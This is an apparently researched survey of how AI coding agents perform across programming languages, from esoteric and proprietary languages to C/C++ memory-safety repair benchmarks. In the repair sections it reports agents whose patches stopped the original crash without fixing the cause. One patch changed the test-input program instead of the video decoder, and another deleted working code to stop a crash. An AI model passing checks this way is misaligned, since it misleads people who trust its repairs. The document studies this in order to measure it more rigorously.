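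Changing the scaffold can also affect results as much as changing the language. Claude Opus 5 resolved 32.0% of the Python tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 8.0% in OpenCode, an open-source one. In C and C++, it did better in OpenCode, but only by one task. The Python comparison is more informative because the model attempted the same 25 tasks in both scaffolds.

Testing agents on the same tasks in different languages would settle the question, but such tasks are hard to make at this scale. For example, seven of the Go tasks come from Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, which has no equivalent version in Rust or C++ where an agent could attempt the same change. MirrorCode comes closest, with the same programs in Go and Ada, but it doesn't test changes to existing code.

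### How small the gap has become

The strongest evidence that the gap is closing comes from SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of 300 tasks from real repositories in nine languages. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 96.6% on it in November 2026.

A total this high limits how badly the model can do in most of the languages. Even if all ten or so failures were in Rust, which has 43 tasks, the model would still have resolved about 77% of the Rust tasks. The same calculation gives a minimum of 67% for C, which has 30 tasks, and 17% for C++, which has 12. It is very unlikely that every failure was in C++, but the total doesn't rule out a serious weakness there.

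Another reason for caution is that the tasks come from public pull requests, so models may have memorized some of the answers, as they had with SWE-bench Verified. Also, when a model solves nearly every task in a benchmark, the scores can show almost no difference between languages, and the remaining differences may appear only on harder tasks. LoLBench is hard enough to reveal them, but it has too few tasks in most languages to measure them, and the six models tested on it don't include Fable 5.2.

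Other results support this. On a code-migration benchmark from Vals, average scores differ by about one point across target languages. On the contest problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a 2025 model, scored 64.0% in Python and 51.7% in Rust with a single attempt. Qwen3.6-35B, a later model of similar size, solved 84% in both languages as an agent. We can't attribute all of that improvement to better training, because the later model could run the tests and try again. But GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same in Python and Rust in 2025 without running any code, so a model doesn't need an agent's tools to do about equally well in both.

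A strong model's Python score is now a reasonable first guess at its score on similar small tasks in other widely used languages, although the work may cost more. It is a much weaker guide to how the model will perform on a multi-million-line system in another language, and it isn't a reasonable guess for languages with almost no public code.

### Why the gaps differ so much

Training data is the most common explanation for why results differ between languages. Nemotron's results support it. Ivanova and colleagues describe Nemotron as a model without explicit training in multiple programming languages, and it solved 64.4% of the problems in Python but 2.8% in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an ordinary coding model of the same size, solved only 27.5% in Python but 24.7% in Rust. Evidently, training can make a model much better at solving problems in Python without making it any better in Rust.

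The amount of code in a language explains less about how well models handle it than one might expect. In *EvoCodeBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a language's market share affects how much training data it has, and so how well models handle it. They cite the TIOBE index, a popularity ranking that gave Python 22.61% and Kotlin 0.97% in January 2026. Yet GPT-OSS-120B did equally well in both, and Qwen did 11 points better in Kotlin than in Go, even though Go is far ahead of Kotlin on GitHub. Wu and colleagues note that one large public collection of code has about 200 gigabytes of Python and only 12 of Rust. Several models still scored equally in those two languages.

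A model probably needs a certain amount of code in a language to learn it at all, but beyond that, the later stages of training may matter more than the amount of code. A model trained to reason through problems mainly in Python could end up with a gap between languages like Nemotron's, and including Rust and Go in that training might mostly remove the gap. This explanation fits the scores, but it is a guess.

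Compilers can widen or narrow the gap. Rust and Java compilers reject programs with mismatched types, so a model that gets a single attempt can fail because of a small mistake unrelated to its algorithm. Ivanova and colleagues found many more such errors in compiled languages than in Python, although wrong answers were still the most common failure in almost every language. An agent can use the compiler's error messages to correct its code. In tests by Chou and colleagues, error messages raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, a series of models from 2024 to 2025, from 48.1% to 59.7% over three rounds of corrections. But a model must also know the language well enough to understand the messages, as Gemma's trouble with OCaml shows.

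Outdated tools can create a gap between languages that has little to do with the model's skill. The version list in *Multi-LCB* includes Scala 2.11.8, released in 2016, and Mono, an older system for running C#. Another part of the paper names a newer C# system, so it's unclear which produced the C# scores. If the older tools were used, correct modern Scala or C# could have failed because the compiler didn't support it. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B did badly in exactly those two languages. DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.3% in Scala, so the old version can't have made the problems impossible, but DeepSeek-R1 may have written in an older style.

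Differences between tasks probably explain more of the variation in published scores than any of these. These differences made Racket look easier than Python in *AutoCodeBench*, and they could account for much of Python's lead in LoLBench. Peng and colleagues found that agents failed most often because they changed only some of the relevant files. When agents were given a list of the files involved and a description of the required interfaces, Opus 5 in Claude Code resolved 34% of the tasks instead of 14%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold resolved 25% instead of 3%. The languages were the same in both conditions. A team with a large C++ system may therefore gain more from telling an agent where to make changes than from finding a model with a better C++ score, at least if the aim is to pass the tests.

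## Languages with little or no training data

Kotlin and OCaml have much less public code than Python, but models have still been trained on a good deal of both. Some companies write software in languages that outsiders never see. *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation* (Chand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that BMW's financial services arm uses to define finance products for each market. Factories program ABB's robots in RAPID, another specialized language. According to *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares and Herbold, 2025), such languages usually appear only in private code.

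Outsiders can't easily test an agent in a company's private language, because they have no compiler for it and no programs to build tasks from. If the company published its own tests, it would add the language to future training data. Researchers therefore substitute public languages that barely appear in training data. Some are new general-purpose languages, and others are esoteric languages that hobbyists designed as puzzles or jokes. Both kinds have public documentation and free tools, so anyone can repeat the tests.

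### Gleam and MoonBit

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) covers two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam had its first stable release in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler came out that December. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 Gleam repositories and 400 MoonBit ones, compared with 22,200 for Racket and 21.5 million for Python.

The researchers translated three sets of short problems into both languages. The hardest set, McEval-Hard, has 227 matched tasks, which also have versions in Python, Java and five low-resource languages (R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket). Four models each wrote one function per problem without running it, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The table shows the percentage of McEval-Hard problems solved.

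| Model | Python | Java | Five low-resource languages | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9 | 86.4 | 52.1 to 84.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 59.3 | 32.3 to 65.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 70.6 | 72.6 | 31.6 to 62.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.0 | 64.7 | 27.0 to 54.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Scores drop much more from low-resource languages to the new ones than from Python to low-resource languages. On the two easier sets, the models solved up to 20% of the Gleam and MoonBit problems, but some of these problems can be solved without knowing the language. One is to compute the volume of a cube, and `return l * l * l` is correct in both MoonBit and Java.

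Most failures in the new languages were syntax errors, including about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as much as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the established languages other than Java, syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures. The models could solve most of the same problems in Python, so the main obstacle was probably writing valid code rather than finding an algorithm.

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach open models the languages. Adding examples or documentation to the prompt helped a little on the hard problems. Further training on public code and documentation helped more, even though there were only about 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. The score on McEval-Hard, averaged over two Qwen models and both languages, rose to about 15%.

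This training has a drawback. Companies release many open models in two versions, a base model that only continues text and an instruct model that also follows requests. Further training can damage an instruct model's ability to follow requests, so the researchers trained the base model instead. They then added the numerical difference between the two released versions to the weights of their newly trained model:

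new weights = further-trained base + (instruct − base)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruct model and 0.46 after further training, its new value is 0.46 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.49. This calculation needs no additional training and runs on ordinary processors. The method raised the average to about 25%. The best results were 26% in Gleam and 33% in MoonBit, both from Qwen 2.5 Coder, which had solved about 32% of the same problems in Haskell with no special training.

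A company with a few million lines of its own code could try the same method on an open model. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and none could compile and correct its code, so the scores near zero are weak evidence about current agents.

### A syntax guide and a compiler

A study of a third new language, Cangjie, does include agents. Cangjie appeared in 2024 as the language for apps on HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated 248 Python problems into Cangjie by hand to create CangjieBench.

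GPT-5 solved 4.8% of the problems from the description alone. It solved 50.4% when the prompt included a short guide to Cangjie's syntax (2,146 tokens, or a few pages), and 66.9% when it ran as an agent in the Codex scaffold with access to the documentation and the compiler.

The guide worked because the models usually failed by using syntax from other languages. Across the six models, this caused 84% of the failures without help. For example, models wrote a Python-style `if x > 0:` where Cangjie requires parentheses. Giving a model a correct Python solution to translate could make this worse. On the function-level problems, GPT-5 with the guide fell from 64.0% to 44.5% when it also received one. The agent did better with the Python solution, probably because it could fix the Python syntax after the compiler rejected it.

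Running as an agent didn't help every model. Kimi-K2 solved 40.7% of the problems in a single attempt with the guide, but 31.9% as an agent with the documentation. Qwen3-Coder also did worse as an agent, in both scaffolds Cheng and colleagues tried. Agents also used a lot of tokens. On the function-level problems, the GPT-5 agent used about 392,000 tokens per problem and solved 84.8%. Ten separate attempts with the guide used about 46,000 tokens, and at least one attempt was correct for 96.3% of the problems. Someone would still need good tests to find the correct attempt.

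A guide is also not always enough for harder problems. Giagnorio and colleagues wrote manuals for Gleam and MoonBit that covered everything their problems required, and Qwen 2.5 Coder still solved only 1.8% of McEval-Hard in Gleam and 6.6% in MoonBit. This doesn't conflict with GPT-5's result on Cangjie, because GPT-5 is a stronger model and its problems were easier.

### Six agents in four esoteric languages

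Esoteric languages are a harsher test. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that can be executed in four directions. Whitespace programs are written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks. A Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) posed the same 80 problems in these four languages and a fifth, Unlambda. The problems are ordinary exercises, such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor, and the best models solved all of them in Python. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages, even with up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter that ran its code. Every model scored zero in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra attributed the low scores to a real limit on the models' ability.

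A follow-up study by two of the same researchers, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), makes that interpretation hard to maintain. The researchers gave the 80 problems to six agents. Each agent worked through all the problems in one language in a single session. It could keep files from one problem to the next and run programs any number of times. It could submit a solution to each problem up to three times, and was told only how many of the six hidden tests had passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, next to each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified.

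| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
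| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

In the earlier study, GPT-5.4 xhigh (GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting) did best in Befunge-98, where it scored 11.2%. As an agent in the later study, it solved every Befunge-98 problem. Public code in the language was just as scarce in both studies, so scarcity can't explain the earlier low score. A strong agent can learn an unfamiliar language if it can run code and build on its earlier work.

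The table also shows that agents with similar scores on a mainstream benchmark can differ widely on esoteric languages. The six agents' scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests Python, and 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scores only 1.4 points below GPT-5.4 xhigh on SWE-bench Verified, but it solves about a ninth as many of the esoteric problems. A company with its own programming language could choose a much weaker agent if it relied on the Python scores.

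The exact sizes of these gaps are less certain. The SWE-bench Verified scores come partly from the models' developers and partly from Vals, an independent tester, so the scaffolds differ. Defective tests in a benchmark also limit how far strong models can outscore weaker ones. The configuration table for the esoteric tests lists Kimi as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which may be an older model than K2.5. Without Kimi, the gap on the esoteric languages would be 75.0 points, and the gap on SWE-bench Verified would still be 6.6.

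Some mainstream benchmarks better indicate how agents will perform in esoteric languages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the same six agents' scores span 33.3 points and rank in nearly the same order as in those languages. This may be because Terminal-Bench also rewards experimenting with unfamiliar tools, though six agents are too few to be sure.

### Programs that write programs

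The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. This technique, called metaprogramming, was not suggested in their instructions.

Brainfuck has no variable names, so a programmer has to remember what each memory cell contains. The code `>>>>>+++<<<<<` moves five cells right to a stored total, adds 3, and moves back. If the programmer later inserts another cell before the total, both groups of arrows need a sixth arrow, and every other move past the new cell needs an extra one. One missed arrow can corrupt everything that follows. An agent can instead write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck code, using a function such as `add("total", 3)` to look up the cell's position and print the right number of arrows. When the layout changes, the agent changes one line and generates the code again.

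On one of the easy problems, Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed the hidden tests. It then switched to writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. The generated code was 24,500 bytes long and passed all six tests. The agents reused their helper functions throughout the session, so later problems took less work.

To find out how much this technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned it in some sessions. The agents had to write their Brainfuck programs directly, though they could still run them. In other sessions, the agents had to write the generator in a particular language.

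| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| No generator | 27 | 29 |

Because only the rule changed, this is good evidence that metaprogramming caused most of the success in Brainfuck. Generators in JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so Python was not essential. The agents needed to organize the work in a language they could already write well. Banning generators also caused large drops in success in Befunge-98.

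### Why advice failed and a library worked

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the weaker agents failed only because they never thought of using a generator. They gave three of these agents written advice, based mainly on Opus 4.6's sessions, to write a generator, build reusable parts, test locally and regenerate faulty parts instead of patching the output. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems without the advice and 12 with it.

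In another condition, the agents also received a small Python library. It could assign memory cells, do decimal arithmetic and print numbers, but it contained no solutions to the problems. Sonnet then solved 64 problems, as many as Opus. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5 without the advice or the library, 8 with the advice alone, and 53 with both. Haiku 4.5 solved 7 with both.

Even with the advice, the models still had to write reusable functions themselves, which was the hardest part. A Brainfuck cell holds a number from 0 to 255, so a program that prints 1,234 has to store the number across several cells and output it digit by digit. A reusable function for printing numbers also has to handle zeros, negative numbers and carrying correctly. Sonnet could combine such functions once it had them, but it apparently couldn't write a reliable set itself. Haiku usually failed even to combine them.

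The researchers varied how often an agent could run its code on each problem, from three times to no limit. Opus improved steadily as the limit rose, while Haiku solved only a few problems at any setting, so access to an interpreter helps only agents that can use its output. Opus also solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet.

A company could apply this by having its engineers, or one strong agent, write and test a library for its private language, then giving the library to cheaper agents. The gain might be smaller than Sonnet's, because the researchers took the library from sessions on the same 80 problems, and its functions were probably the ones those problems needed most.

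No one seems to have published results from later models for these experiments. GPT-5.4 xhigh already scored 99.7%, so a newer model could hardly improve on it. It would be more useful to know whether small and open models can now build their own generators.

### Where the likeness to company languages fails

Esoteric languages are difficult by design as well as rare, and the effects of difficulty and rarity are hard to separate. GitHub has 2,028 repositories tagged as Brainfuck and 125 tagged as Whitespace, yet all six agents did better in Whitespace. A company usually creates a language to make its work easier, so an agent might learn it faster than Brainfuck. But while nobody has to maintain the 24,500 bytes that Opus generated, engineers at a company would have to read the agent's code and change it later.

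New languages are closer to what a company might use, but they don't stay unfamiliar. Gleam had 560 repositories before March 2024 and five times as many 16 months later, and future models will probably train on them, whereas a private language stays out of public training data. New languages also tend to have good documentation. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that learned Cangjie by exploring its documentation and testing code, and did better than fine-tuned models. The paper also warns that this approach depends on well-organized documentation and informative error messages, which an old in-house language may not have.

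Neither kind of stand-in tests knowledge of a business or a machine. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 languages made for particular fields, such as circuit design and robotics. On average, 31% of the programs had valid syntax, but only 12% were correct. One language describes a robot's behavior in XML, a familiar format, and the models got less than 1% of those tasks right. They often wrote valid XML but arranged the robot's actions and conditions incorrectly. Models tended to score lower on languages that required more specialist knowledge, although that pattern is uncertain with only 18 languages. The study included no agents and no top commercial models, so it is better evidence of the kind of error models make than of how often current agents make it.

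Companies that use only Python can face a related problem. Their programs may depend on private libraries, which rarely appear in public training data, as *To See is Not to Master* (2026) points out. A test in a new language doesn't measure how well an agent learns private libraries.

Results from BMW's language show that stand-in languages can also make the work look harder than it is. Chand and colleagues gave two small open models an instruction and the existing files for one market, and asked for the complete updated files. Without any training in the language, one model exactly matched the expected files in 37% of 105 test cases, and the other in 8%. The existing files probably helped, because the models could copy their syntax and leave most lines unchanged. Agents in a company's repository would have the same advantage, but the models in the Gleam and MoonBit tests started with little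 more than a description and the function's first line. After fine-tuning on 774 examples, the two models tested on BMW's language reached 66% and 63%.

The remaining mistakes were often small. Chand and colleagues ran 20 outputs from the better model through BMW's code generator, which turns the company's language into Java and TypeScript, and 18 worked. In one failure, the model invented an attribute type. In the other, it added an attribute to a part of the project where BMW's rules don't allow it. Each needed a one-line correction, and an agent that could run the generator might have found both errors itself. But running the generator wouldn't reveal violations of business rules that it doesn't check.

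## Memory-unsafe code: why passing tests shows less in C and C++

Strong models know C and C++ far better than Gleam or Brainfuck. The harder problem is checking whether their code is correct, because a faulty C program, like the earlier image reader, can pass its tests.

### A C function that passes its tests

The function below counts the characters before the first space in a piece of text. It takes the text's location in memory (`text`) and length (`n`).

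```c
int first_word_length(const char *text, int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (text[i] != ' ' && i < n)
        i++;
    return i;
}
```

For "hello world", it correctly returns 5. Suppose a test stores only the letters of "hello" in a five-byte buffer (a reserved block of memory). C counts positions from 0, so the letters are at positions 0 to 4. The function finds no space there, moves to position 5, and reads that byte before it checks whether 5 is less than `n`. The byte lies outside the buffer and could hold anything. But the loop ends at position 5 whatever the byte is, so the function returns 5 and the test passes. Swapping the two conditions would fix the bug.

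In Python, the same loop fails the test because Python checks that every index is in range. Reading `text[5]` from a five-letter string stops the program with an error that points to the line. An agent that ran this test would find the bug in Python but miss it in C.

The C standard classes the stray read as undefined behavior, which means it sets no rules for what the program does next. Reading one extra byte is usually harmless, but a longer read can disclose private data from nearby memory. Undefined behavior can also make a program behave differently when the compiler changes, because compilers may assume that it never happens. For example, a programmer might write `if (x + 1 < x)` to check whether a number is about to grow too large. Adding 1 to the largest value that a C integer can hold is undefined, so the compiler may treat the condition as always false and delete the check. Python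 avoids this problem because its integers grow as needed.

Another common error is use after free. A C program requests a block of memory, frees it, and then mistakenly uses the old address. The old contents are often still there just after the block is freed, so a short test passes. In a longer run, another part of the program may have taken over the block, and the two parts then overwrite each other's data. Python frees an object only when nothing refers to it any more, which prevents this error in ordinary Python code.

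### What sanitizers and fuzzing add

AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and checks every access, so it would report the read at position 5. It would miss the bug if the test used the quoted text `"hello"`. C adds a zero byte to the end of quoted text, so the function would read a byte that belongs to the text.

Fuzzing tests a program on more inputs. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of them, keeps those that reach new parts of the program, and varies those further. With a sanitizer running, the inputs don't need expected answers, because any memory error counts as a failure. But without expected answers, fuzzing with a sanitizer can't detect a wrong result that involves no memory error. It also can't detect errors in code that the inputs never reach.

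Tests can also miss errors because of how many times they run a program or which tool they use to detect errors. DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between autonomous systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that crashed a program only on its second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded a valid finding. Another flaw was an integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer doesn't detect, and only one team handled it correctly.

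Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes an unusually thorough testing routine at Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript. Most of Bun was written in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. The developers ran their tests under AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock. They still had to fix at least four use-after-free errors in a single release.

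### New C++ written by models

Most studies of agents in C and C++ concern repairs, but agents also write new code. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared C++ solutions to contest problems written by three open models with accepted human solutions. Among programs that ran at least one test, sanitizers reported faults in 15.5% of the models' programs and 4.3% of the human ones. The odds of a report were still about twice as high for the models' code after adjustment for the problem and the share of tests passed.

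Among programs that passed every test, the order reversed, with sanitizers finding faults in 1.8% of the models' programs (14 of 764) and 3.6% of the human ones (27 of 748). Selecting the passing programs removed most of the faults but not all. Only 19% of the models' programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones, so the models' passing programs probably came mostly from easier problems.

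These rates are weak evidence about current agents. The three models are old, and none could run a sanitizer and correct its code. Contest programs are also short and rarely free memory before they finish, which leaves few chances for use-after-free errors. These appeared in fewer than one program in a thousand.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried a model checker, a tool that checks all possible inputs but only up to a limited number of loop steps. It flagged 1,160 programs that the sanitizers had not, although many of its examples used inputs that the contest rules exclude. The sanitizers flagged 537 programs that the model checker had not. In one of these, a counter overflowed after more than two billion steps, but the model checker had examined only the first ten. Tools that scan source code for warning signs without running it flagged human programs about as often as the models' programs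 or more often, so a team that relied on these tools alone would not have seen the models' higher fault rate.

### Repairs that stop one crash

An agent repairing a memory error usually starts with an input that triggers a sanitizer report, and the simplest way to grade the repair is to run that input again. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method for real C and C++ vulnerabilities, and the best agent repaired 34.0% of them. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in a later version of SEC-bench.

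One of their examples, from mruby, shows how little such a pass can mean. Mruby is a compact version of the Ruby language that compiles a program into simple instructions and then executes them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler has to pack them into a list. In one kind of assignment, it failed to allow for two extra arguments and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that executes the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the list's address and read memory outside any valid block.

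The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the first argument was a list. The original input no longer crashed mruby, so the repair passed. But the compiler still packed the arguments incorrectly, and a similar assignment handled by another routine still read out of bounds. If the first argument was a list, it passed the new check, and mruby treated that list's contents as the full set of arguments. It then computed a wrong answer with no error message instead of crashing.

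Agents often make repairs close to the crash. In 81% of its SEC-bench repairs, Codex changed a function on the crash stack, the chain of function calls in progress when the program failed. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack, and Codex still changed a function on the stack in 64% of those. A repair near the crash can be correct, but rerunning the original input doesn't show whether it is.

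### How much do agents remember?

A high SEC-bench score might also reflect fixes that models saw in training. Shen and colleagues scored how similar the agents' repairs were to the developers' historical ones, based on the changed text and the structure of the surrounding code. On average, 25% of the agents' repairs closely resembled the historical fix. The figure was 22.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 24.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands (an open-source scaffold), and 27.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. When the same models received only the faulty code and couldn't run anything, the average was 11%.

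Shen and colleagues treat close resemblance to the historical repair as a sign of memorization. But many memory errors have one obvious repair, such as adding a missing length check, and an agent that can explore the project is more likely to find it. That alone could explain why agents' repairs resembled the historical ones more often. The researchers checked their score against human judgments of whether two patches were similar, which doesn't show whether a model remembered one of them. The 25% is therefore better as evidence that the benchmark is open to memorization than as a measure of how much occurred.

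### PatchBench's three layers of checking

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. It has 213 C and C++ repair tasks from 32 projects. They chose flaws whose historical fix was outside the crash stack, moved each flaw into a newer version of its project, and rewrote the code around it so the old patch would no longer work. They also reviewed every reference fix by hand, because some commits labeled as security fixes had not removed the cause.

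Each agent received the project, the sanitizer report, one crashing input and the commands to build and run the program. It had no web access and could spend up to $5 per task. The researchers then applied three layers of checks:

- **Original crashing input:** The repaired program must run this input without a sanitizer error.
- **Further crashing inputs:** The researchers fuzzed the faulty program for 20 minutes to find other inputs that trigger the same error. The stage that stayed near the path of the original crash found a median of 33 per task. None may cause a sanitizer error after the repair.
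- **Valid inputs:** On inputs that crash neither the faulty program nor a correctly repaired copy, the agent's version must produce the same output as that copy, with no sanitizer errors. It must also pass the project's own tests.

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent passed each layer. An agent solved a task only if it passed all three. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, and here they ran on newer models.

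| Agent | Original crashing input | All crashing inputs | Valid inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands + GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code + Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands + Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands + Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
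| Buttercup | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands + GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenHands + Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The top three agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks but solved only 57% to 59% of them. Across all 11 agents, the averages were 83.1% and 45.3%, so checking only the original input inflates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83.

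That simpler check also misses most of newer models' improvement at real repairs. In OpenHands, GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol are only two points apart when just the original input is rerun, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 42.3%. Spending more helped much less, as raising Codex's limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted its solve rate only to 61.5%, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

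Codex produced 81 repairs that stopped the original crash but failed another check. In 41 of them, it had added a check to the code near the crash that other inputs could get around. Other failed repairs changed what the program did. Claude Code prevented an overflow in assimp, a library that loads 3D models, but its version returned a model with a different number of faces. Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, which analyzes network traffic, by deleting the code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

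Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that comparing a repair's output with that of a correctly repaired copy can reject valid repairs, because two correct programs may differ where the requirements leave a choice. Shen and colleagues tested for this by reading all 18 Codex repairs that failed only the output comparison, and every one was wrong. They also found by hand that 7.1% of the Codex repairs that passed every check left part of the bug's cause in place. Counting these as failures would lower Codex's solve rate from 59% to about 55%.

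These rates don't apply to memory errors in general. PatchBench contains only flaws that are fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes, and only 92 of SEC-bench's 300 tasks are like that. Agents probably do better on the other tasks. Weak tests also let wrong patches through in Python, but PatchBench has no matched Python tasks, so it can't be used to measure how much worse the problem is in C.

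### Manual audits of other repairs

The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge reviewed submitted patches by hand, so a patch had to do more than stop a crash and pass functional tests (*PatchIsland*, 2026). Zhang, Park and colleagues later gave the contest's 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, to Claude Code and a simpler repair agent. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 (46%). One patch caused a memory leak by removing a call that frees memory, and another produced wrong colors along the edges of images.

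Two of the more accurate contest systems had lower error rates, 16% and 21%. A third had no incorrect patches, but it submitted fewer and filtered them strictly, for example by fuzzing each repaired program for five minutes. The accurate systems all did extra checks, such as testing more crashing inputs, fuzzing after the repair, or having a model review the patch. All of these results come from 2025 models.

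In *CodeMechanic*, Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026) ran two repair agents, PatchAgent and San2Patch, on 101 real flaws and read every patch that stopped the original crash. PatchAgent produced 36 such patches. They judged 23 acceptable, meaning that the patch blocked the memory error without breaking the program's intended function, but only five did the same thing as the developers' fix. San2Patch produced 45, of which 17 were acceptable and four did the same thing as the developers' fix. One PatchAgent patch changed the program that feeds test inputs to a video decoder but left the decoder unchanged. Both agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, so current agents should do better.

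Zheng and colleagues propose a more limited repair. Their system only adds a check, just before the dangerous access, that shuts the program down if the access would fall outside the buffer. Even so, only 34 of its 51 patches that stopped the original crash were acceptable, partly because some checks also stopped valid runs. The approach is meant as a stopgap until developers fix the cause, and it suits a file converter better than firmware that has to keep a machine running.

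In an earlier study of 4,080 human security fixes, cited in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), about 7% didn't fully remove the vulnerability. The agents' error rates in these audits are far higher, but the studies used different flaws and standards, so the gap is only a rough guide.

### Agents as bug finders

Agents are now good at finding memory errors, partly because findings are much easier to check than repairs. A single input that crashes the program proves that a bug exists, but a repaired program can run many times without crashing and still contain the bug.

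*REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this difference. A cheap model reads every file and lists possible errors. A stronger model then tries to construct an input that triggers each of the most promising errors, and the system reports only those that a sanitizer confirms. It found 19 previously unknown memory errors in seven projects that fuzzers had tested continuously for five to eight years, for about $300 in total. On 100 benchmark projects, it found 175 errors, while Claude Code found 55 at a similar cost.

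Lbath and colleagues reviewed the published evidence up to November 2026 and conclude that agents find and confirm vulnerabilities as accurately as experts do. For example, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These figures cover all kinds of vulnerabilities, not only memory errors.

The review also includes the best counter-evidence on repairs. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Users of OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, later rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. Lbath and colleagues rate this work as expert-level, but note that repair is the least measured part of the field.

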